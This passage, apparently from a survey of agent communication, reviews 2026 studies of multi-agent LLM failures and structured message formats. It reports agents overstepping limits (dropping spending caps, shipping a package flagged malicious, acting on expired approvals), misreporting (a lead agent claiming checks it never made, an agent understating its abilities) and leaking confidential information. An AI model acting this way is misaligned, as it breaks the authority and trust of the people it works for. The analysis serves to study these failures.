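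These counts help a designer decide what to fix, but they cover only failures, so they do not measure how often agents tell or ask properly. A type label would not help with most of these failures, because an incomplete answer is still incomplete when it is labelled "tell". Requiring confirmation of certain messages might help more. FIPA's protocols have rules of this kind, in which a message's type determines which replies may follow.

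The receiver can also be at fault. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 debates in which open-weight models exchanged answers over several rounds and ended up wrong. In 94.9% of them, the models failed to recover from or correct a mistake. An incorrect framing of the problem persisted in 60% of failed debates but only 8% of successful ones. Language models labelled the debates, and their labels matched human labels well on a sample of 200.

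In these debates, telling an agent the right answer often did not convince it, which fits Cohen and Perrault's distinction between informing and convincing. Pitre and colleagues found that giving agents explicit roles had no detectable effect on failures. But a role labels an agent, so this result does not show what labeling each message would do.

Even when a language model accepts a fact, it may not retain it. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, compare language models with classic knowledge bases, where "tell" permanently adds a statement. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use this in the current session, but its underlying knowledge does not change. An agent that must remember B's report about box 17 therefore needs a separate memory, like the belief base that Jason gives every agent.

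### Delegating to somebody else's agent

Delegation is harder when the two agents work for different organisations. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied agents that could not see one another's files, tools or instructions. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, software releases and contract negotiations. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. They used automatic tagging and human checks to derive 20 types of failure, but their method does not show how common each type is.

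Advertising often had no effect. Agents could look up their peers in a directory, but they mainly contacted a peer when the task named documents that the peer held. Some agents also misjudged their own abilities. One could retrieve web pages with a shell script, but told its peers it had no web access because its browser tool was switched off.

When agents did delegate, they sometimes dropped, narrowed or broadened limits such as price ceilings and approval requirements. Suppose the customer allows A to spend at most 12 on delivering box 17, and A passes the job to B without mentioning the limit. B can then do exactly what A asked and still spend more than the customer authorised. Labelling A's message "delegate" would not restore the missing limit, though a required field for spending limits might.

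Authority also caused trouble. In a software release, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. The word worked much like a message type and its meaning was clear, but no rule gave the security agent the power to stop the release. Singh distinguishes a command's meaning from the right to give it, and that distinction applies here. The case shows that a clear label can fail to change what a recipient does, but there was no matching run without the label, so it cannot show whether labels help on average. In other runs, agents acted on expired approvals or filed records that nobody could trace to the instructions authorising them.

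Agents also rarely questioned what their peers told them. No agent in any run fetched a document again or repeated a query to check a peer's factual claim. One lead agent reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" but had relied entirely on text quoted by a peer. Jason's source labels let a programmer prevent such reliance, but a language-model agent needs an instruction or an outside check.

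Shekkizhar and colleagues draw several proposals from these failures:

- **Authority.** The rules of an exchange should enforce limits on what agents may do. In a sealed-bid auction, awarding the item to the highest authorised bid defeated agents that were trying to deceive.
- **Accountability.** Evaluators should judge each agent by the instructions of the person or organisation it works for. In one dispute, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten outcome checks, although the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information.
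- **Checking.** The protocol should verify important claims itself, because agents do not do so on their own initiative.

They also recommend standard message fields for an agent's capabilities, the source of a claim and what the receiver may disclose. Eon's provenance extension already covers part of this. The fields would make a delegated job easier to trace and check, but they would not specify what B owes A after accepting it. The evidence for them is indirect, because it consists of failures that occurred without them. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared A2A with a direct relay between agents and found no systematic difference in outcomes, but they were comparing ways to transport messages, not message types.

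### Structured messages against free text

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to testing typed messages. Its format, PACT, reduces each message to three fields: the action taken or required, the evidence behind it, and the result. In one test, two copies of the model Qwen3-8B had to answer a question together. Each had five of ten paragraphs, some relevant and some distracting, including one of the two needed to answer the question.

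One question was which of two magazines started first. In free text, an agent used about 480 tokens (pieces of words) to reason about its paragraph and ask its partner for help. The PACT version took about 40. It gave 1844 as the founding year of *Arthur's Magazine*, quoted the evidence and requested the founding year of *First for Women*.

Huang and colleagues also removed fields to see which ones mattered. The score measures how closely the answer's words match the correct answer, out of 100:

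| What the agents sent | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Free text with the full history | 59.5 | 9,384 |
| Action, evidence and result | 69.9 | 6,704 |
| Evidence and result | 64.9 | 6,826 |
| Action and result | 65.2 | 6,741 |
| Result only | 64.3 | 7,571 |

The structured format clearly beat free text here, and it also beat it with two larger Qwen models. But the free-text agents had to reread long passages of each other's reasoning, so part of the gain probably came from shorter messages.

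The action field is the nearest equivalent to a message type, and leaving it out lowered the score by five points. But the field also contains the request, including which fact the sender needs, so removing it is like deleting both "ask" and the question about box 17. Leaving out the evidence lowered the score by almost as much, which suggests that useful content matters at least as much as an explicit act.

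A direct test would send the same words with the correct label, a wrong label and no label, and compare what recipients do. For delegation, it would also have to record whether they finish the job and whether they report a breakdown. None of the experiments above does this.

A valid format does not guarantee a useful message either. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), all 4,992 messages from each of two Qwen models followed the rules on format and length, so software that checked only labels and fields would have approved them. But the smaller model sent an empty question in up to 8 of 100 cases, and the receiver could then give a confident wrong answer. In another test, a sender had to choose rows from a table without knowing which one the receiver needed. A simple program that filled the available space included the right row in 29 of 100 cases, while the two models included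 it in 10 and 19.

Some evidence suggests that information about a message can affect an agent's behaviour separately from the message's wording. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how likely agents are to switch moves in a game after reading different messages. A partner's real message reduced switching by 21 percentage points more than dummy text in the same format. An agent's own text reduced switching by 13 points when the experimenters presented it as the partner's, while the partner's text reduced it by only 4 when they presented it as the agent's own. The effects differed between models, and in one of them a partner's message made switching slightly more likely. Changing "request" to "order" might also alter what an agent does, but the experiment varied only the source and the text.
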